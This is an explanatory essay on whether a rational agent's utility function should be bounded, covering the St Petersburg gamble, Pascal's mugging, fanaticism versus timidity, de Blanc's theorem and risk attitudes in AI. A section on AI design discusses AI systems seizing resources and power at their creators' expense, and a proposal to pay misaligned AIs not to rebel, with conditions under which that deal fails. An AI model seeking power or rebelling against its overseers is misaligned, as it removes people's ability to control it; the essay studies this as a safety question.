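# Should a rational agent's utility function be bounded?

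## Expected utility, bounds and tiny chances of vast payoffs

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose rationally when outcomes are uncertain. An agent who follows it gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks her options by their probability-weighted average utility. The theory leaves her much freedom over the numbers, but since the eighteenth century mathematicians, economists and philosophers have disagreed about whether utility should have a finite upper limit. An agent whose utility has no upper limit will give up any sure good for a tiny chance of something vast enough. If her utility does have a limit, she will at some point refuse a slightly greater risk, however large the possible improvement. Both look like mistakes, and much of the dispute is over which is worse.

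### Utility, money and moral value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She assigns utility 10 to walking dry with her hands free, 5 to walking dry with the umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella gives her utility 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. Each of her options is a prospect, meaning a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities (many authors call this a "lottery" or "gamble").

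If the three utilities are changed to 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it at home. The utilities therefore show both the order of the outcomes and how large the gap between two outcomes is compared with the gap between two others. Nothing else about the utilities matters, so she can multiply them all by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, without changing what she should do.

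A utility function is bounded if the utility of every outcome lies between two fixed, finite limits. Rescaling the function doesn't change the preferences it represents, so an upper limit of 1 and an upper limit of a million can describe the same agent. The size of a limit is therefore meaningful only relative to other differences in utility. For instance, a bound might imply that no gain matters to the agent more than a million times as much as keeping the money in her wallet.

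Utility need not rise in proportion to money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to, because the same sums affect their well-being differently. Each extra year of life may likewise add less to an agent's utility than the one before.

Moral value is a harder case. Suppose that it depends on the number of good lives, and that twice as many good lives are always twice as good. Utility can still be bounded. As Wilkinson (2020) explains in *In defense of fanaticism*, expected value theory ranks prospects by their average moral value, whereas expected utility theory allows utility to be any increasing function of that value, including one that levels off below a ceiling. An agent with such a function agrees that a trillion lives are a thousand times better than a billion, but she doesn't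 rank gambles by their average moral value. In the terms of *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023), she is averse to risk in value itself. She would rather save 10 lives for sure than take an even chance of saving 9 or 11, and she becomes much more cautious as the numbers grow.

There are therefore two quite different reasons someone might have for a bound. She might think that goodness itself runs out, as some people think about extra years of a single life. Or she might think that goodness never runs out and that it is still reasonable to stop taking risks for more of it. (Some philosophers, John Broome among them, doubt that "how much better" has a clear meaning apart from choices among gambles, in which case the two reasons are hard to tell apart.)

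### The St Petersburg gamble

The oldest argument for a ceiling comes from a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, proposed with dice in 1713 and that the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer simplified to a coin. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, the player wins 2^n dollars. Her expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows past every finite number. Yet every prize is finite, and three times in four she wins $4 or less. If she maximises expected money, she should pay any fee to play once.

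Cramer gave two replies in a 1728 letter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. The first was that money beyond ten or twenty million coins is of no further use, which amounts to a bound. The second was that the usefulness of money might grow forever but slowly, like the square root of the amount. His version of the game, with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, would then be worth only about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithm instead, with a similar result.

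The slow-growth reply works for the original game, but in 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger observed that it fails if the prizes are raised enough to offset the slow growth of utility. For an agent with logarithmic utility, let the prize after n flips be e raised to the power 2^n. Its utility is then 2^n, and the expected utility is again infinite. Prizes can be raised in this way for any unbounded utility function, however slowly it grows, so the modern St Petersburg gamble pays directly in utility, giving 2^n units with probability 1/2^n.

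It does not work against a bounded utility function, because no prize can have a utility above the bound. If utility is capped at 2^20, a little over a million, the first twenty terms of the sum still contribute 1 each and all the later terms together contribute 1, so the gamble has an expected utility of 21.

Richard Jeffrey thought that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, since no bank is large enough to honour it. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that an agent still can't ignore the game, because an infinite expectation multiplied by any nonzero probability is still infinite. Unless she is completely certain that the offer is false, it outweighs everything else she is considering. The game also leads agents with unbounded utility into choices that leave them worse off however the coin lands, which is the core of the case for a bound.

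### Pascal's mugging

The problem also arises without infinite sums. In the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987. Even 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the number in the threat, is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) with that many layers.

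The threat is extremely improbable. Solomonoff induction, a well-known way to assign probabilities, halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. Writing the number of victims with one more arrow adds only a few bits, so it lowers the probability by a modest factor while increasing the number of victims by a vastly larger one. The payoff can therefore always be made large enough to outweigh the threat's improbability.

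Yudkowsky considered some ways out and was satisfied with none. One was that the stranger may be just as likely to kill those people if the agent pays, but unless the two chances match exactly, the tiny difference between them, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, still decides the matter. Another was that hypotheses requiring enormous computations might deserve less belief, but the same reasoning favours the view that distant galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, which would take far less computation. The practical worry was that an AI that simply carried out the calculation would lack a person's reflex to laugh at the mugger.

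Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into a promise and supplied numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun meets Blaise Pascal, who admits that his utility function is unbounded, that two happy days are twice as good as one to him, and that he has no aversion to risk. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day, or 1 Util, to him. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for it. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 Utils against a loss of 1, so Pascal hands over the wallet. The mugger's powers are finite, so the problem doesn't come from the mathematics of infinity, which Pascal tries to blame.

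Pascal resists better earlier in the dialogue. He puts the chance of getting back ten times his money at 1 in 1,000, and when the mugger offers 2,000 times instead, he lowers the chance sharply because few muggers have 20,000 livres. This defence is sound as long as his probability of being repaid falls at least as fast as the promised payoff grows. When the mugger claims magical powers, Pascal names a fixed probability and loses the argument.

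A bound on utility lets Pascal refuse the mugger even if the probability he assigns to the promise doesn't fall as the promised reward grows. Suppose his wallet is worth 1 Util to him and no outcome is worth more than 1,000,000. A promise he believes with probability p is then worth at most p × 1,000,000 Utils, so he refuses if p is below one in a million, however many happy days the mugger offers. If p is one in 10 quadrillion, the best possible promise is worth a ten-billionth of a Util. Resisting a threat, such as the one to 3↑↑↑↑3 people, also requires a lower bound on utility, because the threatened outcome gets worse as the number of people grows.

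A bounded utility function protects Pascal only from muggers whose promises he thinks are extremely unlikely to be kept. If he gave a 1-in-1,000 chance to a reward worth 2,000 wallets to him, he would still hand over his wallet, and with a higher bound he would do so at lower probabilities.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas raise the same problem as the mugging without a mugger or a strange way of assigning probabilities to his claims. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one good for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and the probability of getting it by 0.999, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and the holder dies that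 night.

Any way of ranking prospects must respond to this story with one of three properties.

- **Fanaticism:** for any sure good and any positive probability, however small, some finite good at that probability is better. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness; "fanaticism" is Wilkinson's word.
- **Timidity:** some slight drop in the probability of a payoff cannot be made up for by any increase in its size, and this holds however strictly one defines "slight".
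- **Non-transitivity:** some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

To see why there is no fourth possibility, suppose that a ranking is not timid. Then, for some standard of what counts as a slight drop in probability, a large enough payoff more than makes up for any such drop. We can therefore start with any sure good, lower its probability slightly, raise the payoff enough to make the new prospect better, and repeat. If each step cuts the probability by a thousandth of its current value, 13,809 steps bring it below one in a million, and a finite number of steps brings it below any positive level. If the ranking is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the ranking is fanatical.

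The steps can't shrink and stall above some threshold probability, because probabilities just above and just below the threshold both count as close to it. Two slight drops are therefore enough to cross it.

This argument doesn't use expected utility, so it also applies to an agent who refuses the devil because she ignores very small probabilities. She is timid too. The argument also works when the payoffs are unselfish. In *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, Francis lets each ticket save ten times as many lives as the last. Refusing a swap then looks worse, because other people bear the consequences of the agent's caution.

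For agents who do maximise expected utility, the choice between fanaticism and timidity is exactly the choice about the bound. Give the outcome with no payoff utility 0, and let x be any good with positive utility u(x). The proof takes two lines:

1. If utility has no upper bound, then for any probability p > 0 some finite y has u(y) > u(x)/p, so p × u(y) > u(x) and the long shot is better.
2. If utility never exceeds B, choose a p smaller than u(x)/B; then p × u(y) < u(x) for every y, and no long shot at that probability is better.

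As an example of timidity, suppose an agent's utility for x years of happy life is x/(x + 100). This utility is 0 for no years, 1/2 for 100 years, and always below 1.

| Swaps made | Years | Probability | Utility of the years | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00990 | 0.00990 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.99900 | 0.09091 | 0.09082 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.99800 | 0.50000 | 0.49900 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.99700 | 0.90909 | 0.90637 |
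| 4 | 10,000 | 0.99601 | 0.99010 | 0.98614 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.99501 | 0.99900 | 0.99402 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.99401 | 0.99990 | 0.99392 |

She makes five swaps, which give her a probability of about 0.995 of living 100,000 years. She refuses the sixth because the extra 900,000 years would raise the utility of her prize by about 0.09 per cent, while the ticket would cut her chance of getting it by 0.1 per cent. Offering her more years could not change her mind, because at the sixth ticket's probability even an endlessly long life, with utility approaching 1, would give her an expected utility of only 0.99401, just short of what she already has.

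Where she stops depends on the 100 in the formula, and expected utility theory does not fix that number. If it were a billion, she would keep swapping until she held a ticket for a trillion years. A bound guarantees that the agent stops somewhere, but if it is badly chosen, she may stop long after her chance of survival has become hopeless, or long before a reasonable person would have had enough.

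Slow growth in utility does not guarantee that an agent will stop accepting the devil's swaps. An agent whose utility is roughly the logarithm of the years she lives would stop after about a thousand swaps, with a 37 per cent chance of about 10^1,000 years. But if the devil raises the prizes fast enough, she will accept every swap, however small her chance of a prize becomes.

The remaining option is to give up transitivity, which the philosopher Larry Temkin has discussed at length. The agent could then call every swap an improvement and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first. Few decision theorists are willing to give up transitivity, and it is assumed from here on.

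That leaves fanaticism and timidity. The question of whether a rational agent's utility function should be bounded can be read as asking whether rationality requires a bound, so that an agent without one is making a mistake, or merely permits one. A proof that unbounded utility is incoherent would show that a bound is required, while absurd consequences of bounded utility would count against both claims. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends a position in between, on which rational agents may differ widely in their attitudes to extreme risks and only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite are ruled out.

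## The case for a bound, for people and for AI agents

After Menger, arguments for a bound drew on the axioms of rational choice. Peter Fishburn pointed out in 1970 that Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms imply a bound. Kenneth Arrow had observed in 1965 that unbounded utility violates the standard axiom of continuity, because any chance of playing a gamble like Menger's, however small, is worth more than every finite payoff. A sceptic can reply that continuity is assumed mainly to make the mathematics easier. More recent arguments for a bound start from the problems that unbounded utility causes for the agent herself.

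### Lin's wasted trip

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) describes Lin, who values every extra dollar equally, is neutral towards risk, and owns a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble. The gamble's expected payoff is infinite, so she values her ticket above any finite sum.

Lin sees an advertisement from someone in Long Beach who will trade $100 and a ticket for the same game, played with a different coin, for her ticket. The return fare is $50, so the trip looks like a gain of $50, and she goes. When she arrives, she reads on her phone that the other coin has already landed heads, on the fourth flip, which makes that ticket worth $16. The swap would now bring her $116, but she values her own unplayed ticket at more than that, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

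She was certain to lose $50 from the start, because she would have kept her own ticket even if the other had paid a billion dollars.

If Lin foresaw this, she would stay at home, but Russell and Isaacs describe a second case in which the stranger comes to her. He will tell her how her own coin landed and then offer his unplayed ticket in exchange for hers plus $100. She knows she will accept, because her own winnings will be finite whatever he tells her. Before she hears the result, that trade amounts to paying $100 to swap her ticket for an identical one, so she pays $50 to keep him away. She could have kept the $50 by letting him come and refusing the trade.

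Call the tickets A and B. Lin prefers A whatever she learns about B's result, and she prefers B whatever she learns about A's result. This violates the **Countable Sure Thing Principle**, which applies to any question whose possible answers can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It says that if one option is at least as good as another given each answer, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better given some answer, it is better overall. The principle makes A better than B when applied to the question of when B's coin first landed heads, but it makes B better than A when applied to the same question about A's coin.

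For questions with finitely many answers, this is in effect Savage's Sure Thing Principle, one of the foundations of expected utility theory. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, quotes Savage's example of a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election and would also buy it if the Democrats won, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result.

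Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for the finite principle do not depend on the number of answers. Someone who violates it will, in some situations, follow a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another available to her. She will sometimes pay to avoid information, and she will reject the advice of a friend who shares her values and beliefs but has learned more. Lin has all of these problems. Questions with infinitely many answers are also ordinary. Before looking out of the window, nobody has a finite list of everything that might be outside.

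Some arguments for the finite principle don't extend so easily to questions with infinitely many answers. Russell and Isaacs mention those about long-run results and about bookmakers who offer all their bets at once. A defender of unbounded utility could support the finite principle with these arguments alone, but she would then have to explain why accepting a sure loss is a mistake only when a question has finitely many answers.

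### Goods that are infinitely better

The principle requires what Russell and Isaacs call **Limitedness**, which doesn't quite amount to a bound. Under Limitedness, there is no infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from some fixed baseline. One prospect is at least twice as good as another if an even chance of getting it, with the baseline otherwise, is at least as good as getting the other for sure. Lin's prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on violate Limitedness.

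Maggie, another of their characters, can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. No assignment of ordinary numbers to the three outcomes can represent this preference. But she satisfies the Countable Sure Thing Principle, because she can't keep doubling the value of her prospects forever.

Russell proved that complete and transitive preferences satisfy the principle exactly when lists of bounded numbers can represent them. The agent compares two prospects by the expected value of the first number in the list, uses the second only to break a tie, and so on. The lists can be infinitely long, and some goods can be infinitely better than others, but there can be no endless sequence of goods each infinitely better than the last. Russell therefore calls the demand for a bounded real-valued utility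 function "an overreaction". The demand is correct only if we also assume that no prospect is infinitely better than another.

This extra freedom doesn't help someone who wanted a bound in order to resist Pascal's mugger. Maggie gives up the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small, whereas an agent with ordinary unbounded utility takes a small chance only if the prize is big enough to make up for the odds. If the argument is sound, it still rules out the unbounded utility functions that most people in this debate have in mind. Russell and Isaacs are not certain that it is sound, because of what it implies about very long lives and large numbers of people.

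### Fanatics who reject expected utility

Lin's story will not persuade someone who rejects the Sure Thing Principle. Beckstead and Thomas argue against every fanatical ranking of prospects, whether or not it follows expected utility theory.

For a fanatic, given any payoff x₀, there is some x₁ so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for sure, some x₂ so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for sure, and so on. A gamble could pay x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, and in general xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. For each n, this gamble always does at least as well as a simpler one that pays xₙ in the same circumstances and otherwise nothing. The simpler gamble is already better than xₙ₋₁ for sure, so the full gamble is too. The full gamble is therefore better than every one of its possible outcomes.

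The fanatic now has to give up one of two principles:

- If one prospect is better than each possible outcome of another, it is the better prospect. (Applied to the gamble above, this would make it better than itself.)
- If one prospect turns out at least as well as another no matter what, it is at least as good.

Beckstead and Thomas find both compelling, the second especially. An agent with a suitable bound can keep both.

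Fanatics also have problems with infinite payoffs, such as an endless happy life. An infinite payoff must be at least as attractive as any finite payoff at the same probability, so a fanatic prefers any chance of it to every finite good. With one more fairly modest assumption, she will also accept any finite loss to raise that chance slightly.

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything they had on searching for one instead of building a utopia. Fanatics today might behave more normally, because a flourishing civilisation is also the most likely to find an infinite payoff if one exists. But their reasons would still be peculiar: their main reason not to smoke would be that non-smokers are more likely to live until someone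 discovers how to make life endless.

### Keeping unbounded utility

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne replied to arguments of this kind in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004). They point out that when an agent has infinitely many plans to choose from, every plan may be worse than some other, so she can't be blamed for passing up a better one. They also argue that an agent can choose rationally at each moment and still end up with a sure loss, because she can't bind her later self.

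Russell and Isaacs answer that the first point doesn't apply to Lin, because she could have stayed at home, and no other plan beats that one in every case. The second point does apply to her, but it applies equally to someone whose choices guarantee a loss over a finite number of possibilities. Anyone who relies on it can therefore no longer use one of the main arguments for expected utility theory.

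Others have tried to extend the theory to unbounded utility. Peter Wakker showed in 1993 how to change the axioms of Savage and others so that an agent can have unbounded utility and still rank in the usual way every prospect with a finite expectation. This is enough for most of economics and statistics, but it leaves out the St Petersburg gamble. Zachary Goodsell, in *Decision Theory Unbound*, defends unbounded utility in ethics and looks for principles that also cover prospects without a finite expectation. Any such theory must reject the Countable Sure Thing Principle. These proposals show that a consistent theory can allow unbounded utility, so the case for a bound depends on how bad it is to choose as Lin does.

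### De Blanc's theorem

Wakker's approach works for an agent if every prospect she faces has a finite expected utility. But de Blanc showed in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that a sufficiently open-minded agent faces a prospect without one whenever she considers doing something new.

His agent chooses among numbered actions, and her environment responds to each with a numbered outcome. She has tried finitely many actions. The theorem makes three assumptions about her.

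- She gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits what she has seen so far. (A rule is computable if some program, given any action, works out the outcome.)
- Her probabilities don't shrink too fast. There is a computable function that gives, for the rule computed by program number n, a positive floor below which its probability doesn't fall. A floor of 1/2ⁿ would do, up to a constant factor.
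- Her utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is never less than that of some unbounded computable function.

The proof then goes as follows.

1. Choose any untried action k. Let B(n) be the largest outcome for k that any program numbered up to n produces, ignoring programs that never finish.
2. Every computable function falls below B infinitely often. If one didn't, we could add a constant to get a computable function F that is always above B. There is a program that finds its own number, m, and outputs F(m). But then B(m) is at least F(m), which is a contradiction. (The "Busy Beaver" numbers in computer science outgrow every computable function in a similar way.)
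3. For each n, take the program that produced the outcome B(n) and turn it into a hypothesis about the environment. The new hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has seen, and for every untried action it predicts an outcome whose utility is at least B(n) in absolute value. A computer can do this rewriting, so there is also a computable floor under the new hypothesis's probability.
4. Since 1 divided by that floor is computable, B(n) is at least as large infinitely often. Each time, the probability of the hypothesis multiplied by its utility is at least 1 in absolute value.

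The expected utility of k is a sum over all hypotheses, and infinitely many of its terms have size 1 or more, so the sum does not converge. The same is true of every other untried action, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. When her utility function is computable, her expected utilities are finite if and only if the function is bounded.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extends the result to an agent who acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything she will ever perceive. If her utility is unbounded above, and she could confirm from a finite stretch of perceptions that it will exceed any given level, then the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. Learning doesn't help, because the environments that cause the problem predict everything she has seen so far with certainty, so the evidence can't make them less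 probable.

### Escapes from the theorem

A bound is the simplest solution, as de Blanc says, but the agent could instead have a different prior (its probabilities before it has any evidence). The economist Robin Hanson suggested one in response to Yudkowsky's version of Pascal's mugging. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist and one of them decides the fate of them all, your chance of being that person is about 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3. Under a prior of this kind, probabilities fall as fast as the stakes rise. They also fall below every computable floor, so de Blanc's proof no longer works.

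Yudkowsky returned to this idea in a 2013 post, *Pascal's Muggle*, and found that it makes the agent impossible to persuade. If the mugger tore open the sky and showed her the people, she would still have to conclude that she was hallucinating, since no evidence a human could receive could outweigh so large a penalty. Hanson's reasoning also depends on the number of people affected, but Bostrom's mugger offers a thousand quadrillion happy days to Pascal alone, and it is not obvious why that promise should be penalised.

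Alternatively, the agent could drop most of the computable hypotheses, perhaps keeping only those that known physics allows. She would then give probability zero to possibilities that her evidence doesn't rule out, and if one of them were true, she could never find out.

Another possibility is an uncomputable utility function, though few such functions help. The 2007 theorem still applies if any unbounded computable function lies below the agent's utility, as one does when her utility is proportional to money or lives. De Blanc gives one exception, in which her utility is the length of the shortest program that could generate her perceptions. If the environment computed by program n has a probability of roughly 1/2ⁿ, the utility it gives her grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n, so her expected utility is finite. But no agent could calculate this utility, and it is hard to see why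 anyone would want to maximise it.

De Blanc's theorem is therefore a strong argument for bounding the utility of an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis. People don't do this, so the case for bounding their utility rests mostly on the arguments about Lin and about dominance.

### Bounded utility in AI design

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general-purpose learning agent, gives every computable environment some probability. It avoids the problem because its total reward is bounded. Each step's reward comes from a finite set, and the weights on later rewards shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If no reward is above 1 and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total can't exceed 1.

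Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let AIXI pursue any continuous utility function over its whole history. Continuity means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Since the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, every such function is bounded. But a bound alone does not guarantee that a best policy exists. In one example, an agent that first presses a button at step t gets a reward of 1 − 1/t. The reward never exceeds 1, but there is no best policy because waiting one more step is always better.

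A bound doesn't by itself stop an AI from going to extremes, either. Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if it fills an order and 0 if it doesn't, and its chance of success is already 0.999. If it could raise that chance to 0.9999 by using all the machines, money and electricity it could get, it would gain 0.0009 in expected utility. It would take even that small gain, because nothing in its utility function counts against using those resources. It would hold back only if its utility function also gave enough weight to the resources it used or the harm it did. Wyeth and Hutter themselves say that AIXI, whose total reward is bounded, would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose.

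In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose another way to use a bound for safety: training AIs whose utility levels off as they acquire more resources, so that people can pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. In their main example, an AI with wealth of w dollars has utility 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never reaches 1. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe, and that people are 51 per cent likely to pay what they promise. It will cooperate if promised about $394, whereas a risk-neutral AI would require almost the whole universe.

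This AI's timidity would be absurd in a person, but its makers don't need it to have sensible tastes. The scheme fails once the AI is almost sure of winning. If it gives a rebellion a 0.9999 chance of success and the promised payment a 0.999 chance of arriving, no payment is large enough, because a 0.999 chance of unlimited wealth is worth less to it than a 0.9999 chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope to make deals with weaker AIs first. Their formula also has no lower limit if the AI can go into debt, so someone could still extort it by threatening an enormous loss.

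Today's language models have no explicit utility function that a designer could cap. Developers train them mostly to predict text and then adjust their behaviour with further training, so a model's attitude to risk is a tendency that researchers have to instil and measure.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to give four open-weight models the attitude to risk that Thornley and MacAskill recommend. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as if it were always given that description. The two Gemma models came close to matching copies that were given the description, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The caution learned from open-ended situations carried over to bets with explicit odds. In the Gemma models, it also carried over strongly to bets over computing time, but only weakly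 to bets over lives saved. The larger Gemma model became too cautious about gambles near the point where it was meant to be indifferent. The training also had the unintended effect of making all four models favour immediate rewards more.

Without such training, newer models tend to be closer to risk-neutral. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, found that GPT-4.1 valued a 50 per cent chance of winning 20 tokens at 7.57 tokens, and GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which they count as perfectly risk-neutral. They think newer models increasingly just calculate the expected value. Yet when the average payoff of a bet rose from $10 to $10 million, all four frontier models in that test became more cautious. Claude Sonnet 5 valued the smallest bets at about 10 per cent below their average payoff and the largest at about 24 per cent below. GPT-5.6 Sol's discount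 grew from nothing to about 8 per cent.

Growing caution of this kind is not evidence of a bound. On the same bets, an agent with no other wealth and logarithmic utility, which is unbounded, would apply a 13 per cent discount. Thornley and MacAskill's example AI would apply a discount of almost 50 per cent to the largest bets. The bets also all had even odds, so the results don't show how these models would respond to a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast payoff.

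## The case against a bound

A bound would have kept Lin at home and stopped Pascal from handing over his wallet, but it also commits an agent to choices that look like plain mistakes. Russell and Isaacs find some of these choices hard to accept, even though their own argument supports something close to a bound.

In an example from the philosopher Vann McGee, an agent with bounded utility who likes Snickers bars at all would rather have one than a small enough chance of anything else, however good. The agent in the devil's story, for instance, has utility x/(x + 100) for x years of happy life. If the bar is worth as much to her as a first minute of life, she would choose it over a one-in-60-million chance of a happy life of any finite length. If her utility had a similar lower bound, she would also accept the same chance of any amount of torture to get the bar. It is hard to believe that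 no prize or penalty could be large enough to change her choice, even though people do run tiny risks for chocolate when they drive to a shop.

The other example is a Methuselah who has the same utility function and is already sure of 200 billion happy years. He won't accept a one-in-a-billion risk of dying today in exchange for a longer life, however long, even though most people take a bigger risk than that on a short car journey.

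Someone who thinks, like Bernard Williams, that a long enough life stops being worth extending may accept Methuselah's caution. Such caution is harder to accept when other people's lives are at stake, because the billionth person saved has as much to lose as the first.

### What timid agents refuse

Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle in which a machine saves 1,000 lives if someone draws the golden ticket, which has a probability of 0.1. The first change to the machine makes it save 10,000 lives but gives it a 1 per cent chance of failing, in which case it saves 999. This looks like an obvious improvement. Each later change multiplies the number saved when the machine works by ten and lowers the number saved when it fails by one. After 1,000 changes, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives if it works and nobody if it fails, so its overall chance of saving anyone is 0.099. An agent who thinks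 that the final machine is no better than the original must reject at least one of the changes.

Suppose her utility for saving n lives is n/(n + 10), which makes her timid in this way. She accepts the first five changes. The sixth would give her a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a billion people instead of 100 million, but she refuses it because it also brings a 0.1 per cent chance of saving 994 people instead of 995. Her limit is very low, but agents with higher limits make the same kind of choice when the numbers are larger.

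The objection doesn't require small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a coin toss in which option A gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10^80 years on heads and one extra second of misery on tails. An agent with a bounded utility function prefers A if the utility of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the bound. For example, if the utility of x years of happy life is x/(x + 100), going from 10^10 to 10^80 years adds about as much utility as the first 32 seconds of happy life. The agent therefore chooses A if a second of misery is more than 32 times as bad as a second of happiness is good.

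An agent whose utility is bounded below would similarly accept 10^80 years of misery instead of 10^10 if a coin lands heads, in order to avoid a trivial harm if it lands tails. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible, since further years of misery don't seem to become less bad.

### Long shots that a bounded agent takes

An agent with a bounded utility function still chases some long shots, so never chasing them can't be the reason to accept these problems. In Beckstead and Thomas's "lingering doubt" case, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but they can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation forged them to hide a history of horrors. One plan would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

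The second plan can have the higher expected utility. Suppose that utility is v/(v + K), where v is the value of the whole of history and K is the value at which utility reaches half its limit. If the records are true, v is a million times K, and if they are forged, v is close to zero. Each benefit then adds about a trillion times as much utility if the records are forged. Even if the chance of forgery is one in a billion, helping one person in 500 if the records are forged adds more expected utility than helping everybody if they are true.

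Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that no reasonable theory can fully satisfy our dislike of long shots. He points out that most real choices are not between a certainty and a tiny chance. A voter, for instance, slightly shifts the odds of an election that could go either way. Someone who dislikes fanaticism might therefore want a rule that always ranks a sure gain of one good day above moving a one-in-a-million probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the two outcomes are.

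An agent who follows this rule can accept a series of trades that is certain to leave her worse off. Suppose she starts with 1,000,001 good days for certain, and someone offers her a million trades, one for each of the equally likely results of a lottery. Each trade gives her one more day whatever happens but takes away 1,000,001 days if its result comes up. The rule requires her to accept each trade. Exactly one result will come up, so she gains 1,000,000 days, loses 1,000,001, and ends with 1,000,000, one fewer than she started with.

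Replacing the day with some other improvement doesn't help, as long as every outcome can be made better. An agent with bounded utility and no best outcome avoids the circle only by breaking the rule somewhere and preferring a tiny shift in probability to a sure gain. She still refuses the devil's later tickets, so this isn't an argument for fanaticism as defined earlier, but it does weaken the intuitive case for a bound. Tarsney thinks people who dislike fanaticism should instead allow an agent to have no preference either way in such cases.

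### Raising the stakes

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* goes further and argues that we should accept the long shots. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. He admits that funding it seems wrong, but he doesn't trust the intuition, because people judge small probabilities badly. Jurors in one experiment were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

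These findings are a good reason to be wary of intuitions about tiny probabilities. But people are also bad at grasping huge numbers, and the intuition that each of the devil's swaps is worth making depends on such numbers.

Wilkinson's first argument is a version of the devil's tickets. It rests on what he calls **Minimal Tradeoffs**, the principle that there is some fixed proportion by which we can always cut a payoff's probability and make up for it with a large enough increase in the payoff's size. He concedes that an opponent could reject this, so he adds a dilemma based on **Scale Independence**, the principle that multiplying every payoff in two prospects by the same positive number doesn't change which prospect is better.

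If an agent is not a fanatic, then for some number of lives v and some small probability ε, she never prefers an ε chance of saving more lives, however many, to saving v for sure. This leaves open how she treats sure goods smaller than v.

- Perhaps an ε chance of saving enough people is better than saving some smaller number, w, for sure. Multiplying all the payoffs by v/w turns the sure good into v, which no payoff at probability ε can beat. Her preference has changed, so she violates Scale Independence.
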